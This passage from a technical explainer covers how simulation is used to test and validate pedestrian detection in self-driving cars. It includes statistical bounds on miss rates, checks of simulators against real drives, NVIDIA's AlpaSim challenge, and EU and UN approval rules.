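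Monitors can also measure how far a frame's features lie from those of the training data. This works poorly if the training data is simulated. A network's features usually separate real frames from rendered ones, so the monitor would raise an alarm on nearly every real frame. The developer needs real recordings as the reference, but they do not have to be labelled.

False alarms limit how sensitive any monitor can be. A sensor running at ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that raises a false alarm on one frame in a thousand interrupts the car 36 times an hour. Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces these interruptions but delays the response to a real failure.

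Errors that the detectors share are the hardest to catch. If a camera detector and a LiDAR detector were both trained on simulated streets without construction vehicles, they may both overlook the same excavator, so their agreement is weak evidence that the road is clear.

### How many encounters a test needs

A test can establish only a miss rate that its size supports. Take an encounter to mean one pedestrian crossing the car's path, and a miss to mean that the detector finds her too late for the car to stop. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

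(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. If a detector passes 3,000 encounters without a miss, its miss rate is probably below 0.1%. A car that meets 100 such pedestrians a day could still miss one every ten days. A single miss in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer needs about 4,700 encounters to support the same 0.1%.

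Each condition has its own upper bound. If only 30 of the 3,000 encounters took place at night in the rain, the upper bound for those conditions is about 10%.

Consecutive video frames do not count as separate encounters. A pedestrian in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames at ten frames a second. If the detector misses her because of her dark coat, it will probably miss her in most of them. A standard correction for n frames in groups of m, with a correlation ρ between the results within a group, is

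effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Suppose the 3,000 test cases are frames from 60 pedestrians, 50 frames each. If the correlation between frames of the same pedestrian is ρ = 0.5, they are equivalent to about 118 independent cases, and the upper bound is 2.5%. If ρ = 1, they are equivalent to 60, and the bound is 5%. Frames of different pedestrians can also be correlated if the pedestrians crossed the same street on the same sunny afternoon.

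Reusing a test also weakens it. If a developer finds a miss, retrains the detector and runs the same 3,000 encounters again, a result with no misses may mean only that the detector has learned those encounters. The formula applies only to new encounters drawn from the conditions in which the car will drive.

A developer can use a simulator to generate a test set as large as three million pedestrian encounters. If the detector missed none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate would be one in a million, but only for simulated pedestrians. To apply that bound to real pedestrians, the developer has to show that the detector fails in the simulator in the cases where it would fail on the road.

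### Checking the simulator against the road

The most direct check is to record real encounters, re-create each one in the simulator and run the same detector on both versions. Similar averages are not enough. Suppose the detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real recordings and 900 in the simulated copies:

| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Found in reality | 820 | 80 |
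| Missed in reality | 80 | 20 |

The detector's recall is 90% on both the real and simulated versions, and the two results agree on 84% of pedestrians. Two unrelated tests with 90% recall would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. The simulator reproduced only 20 of the 100 real misses, so it is almost useless for predicting which pedestrians the detector will miss.

Kang et al. and Lim et al. each ran detectors on real drives and on re-created versions of them. Both papers reported only average scores, so readers can't tell whether the detectors failed on the same objects in both versions.

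A looser check is whether the simulator ranks systems correctly. If three detectors score 50, 60 and 70 in simulation and 20, 25 and 30 on the road, the two sets of scores are perfectly correlated. A developer could use the simulator to choose the best of the three, but its simulated score would greatly overstate its performance on the road.

For *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Buitenweg (2025) trained driving programs in CARLA, tested them in Gym-Duckietown, a much simpler simulator of a model town for small robots, and then ran them on a physical robot. Performance in Gym-Duckietown correlated strongly with performance on the robot. That simulator closely resembles the robot's real surroundings, which may explain much of the correlation. Buitenweg still considers real-world testing essential. The thesis covers steering a robot through a model town, so it is weak evidence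 about detecting pedestrians in traffic.

Simulated runs can also make a small real test more precise without replacing it. NVIDIA reports that its Sim2Val framework reduced the variance of key real-world metrics by adding runs from AlpaSim, its open driving simulator. A standard technique for this is the control variate. Suppose a developer has 100 real runs, a simulated copy of each, and 10,000 further simulated runs. The estimate of real performance is

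estimate = R − β · (S_paired − S_all)

where R is the average real score, S_paired the average of the 100 simulated copies, S_all the average of all simulated runs, and β a fitted constant. If the 100 runs happened to be easier than usual in the simulator, the formula lowers the real average to compensate. With many simulated runs, this multiplies the variance by about 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between paired real and simulated scores. At ρ = 0.9, the 100 real runs are worth about 500, and at ρ = 0.5 only about 133.

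The technique helps less with rare failures. If the detector misses nobody in the 100 real runs, every real result is the same, so the developer cannot estimate the correlation.

### AlpaSim and the problem of a shared simulator

AlpaSim is also the basis of a public competition organised by KE:SAI, NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab. The competition tests complete driving systems in scenes rebuilt from recorded drives by neural reconstruction. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) explains that the testing is closed-loop because a small planning error can change later observations and risks, which a test on fixed recordings misses.

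Comparing a planned path with the recorded one can even reward dangerous driving. In KE:SAI's example, the recorded human driver was going 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane at 70 km/h averages 18.75 m from the recorded positions, while one that swerves 1.8 m off the road averages only 0.90 m. A simplified version of the NAVSIM score, which checks for errors like leaving the road, gives the slower plan 0.70 and the swerve zero.

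The challenge has two tracks, one based on the Physical AI AV dataset and one on nuPlan. Each driving system has to fit in 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds. The organisers run it on thousands of private scenes from ten countries. Every team gets the same fixed number of official submissions, which limits how much anyone can tune a system to the test.

The challenge scores collisions, road departures and lack of progress, so a detector's errors count only when they change the driving. A failure could also come from the rendering, because closed-loop driving takes the car off the recorded path, where reconstructions get worse.

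A shared simulator is a bigger problem when developers also train in it. A detector can learn to rely on a flaw in the simulator and score higher as a result, because the test data has the same flaw. For example, the LiDAR intensity model in *Synth It Like KITTI* helped slightly in simulation but hurt performance on real recordings, so a developer who tested only in the simulator would have kept it.

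AlpaSim is one of NVIDIA's tools for training driving models in a closed loop, and NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* presents such training alongside the AlpaSim challenge. Private test scenes stop a model from memorising the streets, but not from relying on rendering artefacts that the training and test images share. SimScale's gains on rendered test images may come partly from such artefacts. Testing in a second, independently built simulator would expose some of this reliance, and testing on labelled real recordings would expose more.

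### What the rules require

In the EU, fully automated vehicles need type approval under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. Manufacturers must control hazards that include false and missed detections. They must also show that the system does not increase risk compared with human driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario.

The 2022 text allows simulation to support approval, but not to be the only basis for it or to replace the listed physical tests. In one of these tests, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h. In another, for parking facilities, the dummy is hidden at first. A false-alarm test requires that the car not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a harmless object such as a manhole lid, which is a sensible check on a detector trained on little radar clutter.

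These tests show that a function works, but they reveal little about rare failures. Ten successful runs put the upper bound on the miss rate at 26%. Evidence about rare failures has to come from larger tests and from the reports that the regulation also requires once the vehicles are on the road.

A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence has to show that the simulation is credible. It documents the data behind its models, identifies the parameters that affect the results most, and compares simulated results with real ones. Suggested measures for this comparison include detection rate, position over time and the start of braking. The manufacturer sets the allowed difference between simulated and real results and has to justify it to the approval authority.

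It also has to estimate the simulator's uncertainty and add safety margins accordingly. If a simulated car stops 75 cm short of a pedestrian, but the simulator's stopping distances are uncertain by 1 m, the run should not count as a pass. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research body, has written technical guidance on assessing such tools.

The regulation sets these credibility rules for simulation used in validation. A developer who trains a detector on CARLA frames and tests it only on real recordings would not be using simulation for validation. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, changing the annex that contains the tests and adding a new annex.

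The UN regulation is newer and not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it should take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that 62 states belong to the agreement, so 13 objections would stop it, and that a UN official expects the rules to apply from January 2027. The United States, Canada and China backed identical rules under a separate agreement, which does not oblige countries to accept each other's approvals.

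The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools are credible and to support their safety claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph under which assessors judge whether the three kinds of test together cover enough situations. Foretellix sells software for measuring this coverage, so it has an interest in reading the paragraph strictly. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describe a regulation that relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass marks.

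Rules for training data are less developed. In September 2025, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, submitted its *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* to the UN process. GlobalAutoRegs lists a UN reference document on AI for June 2027. It also reports that experts are still discussing credibility levels for virtual tests that could replace physical ones. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles, covers datasets as part of developing an AI system.

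### What developers disclose

When companies describe their use of simulation, they often mean training or testing driving decisions, so their descriptions reveal little about how they train detectors. Chitta (2026), in *World Modeling for Physical AI*, writes that deployed systems already rebuild recorded drives, alter the traffic in them and use the results to train or evaluate driving. His main example is World Engine, which generates rare events such as cut-ins and near-misses as boxes and paths. Learning from recorded human driving remains the main way to improve the system.

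A driving model trained this way covered 200 km in Shanghai without human intervention. LEAD's models have not yet had this kind of test. By the same 3/n rule, 200 km supports only the claim that interventions happen less than about once every 67 km.

NVIDIA has been more specific about perception, describing how it added generated images of distant cars to real training data. Researchers at Waabi, a self-driving truck company, built UniSim, but a research paper does not show how a company trains the detectors in its own vehicles.
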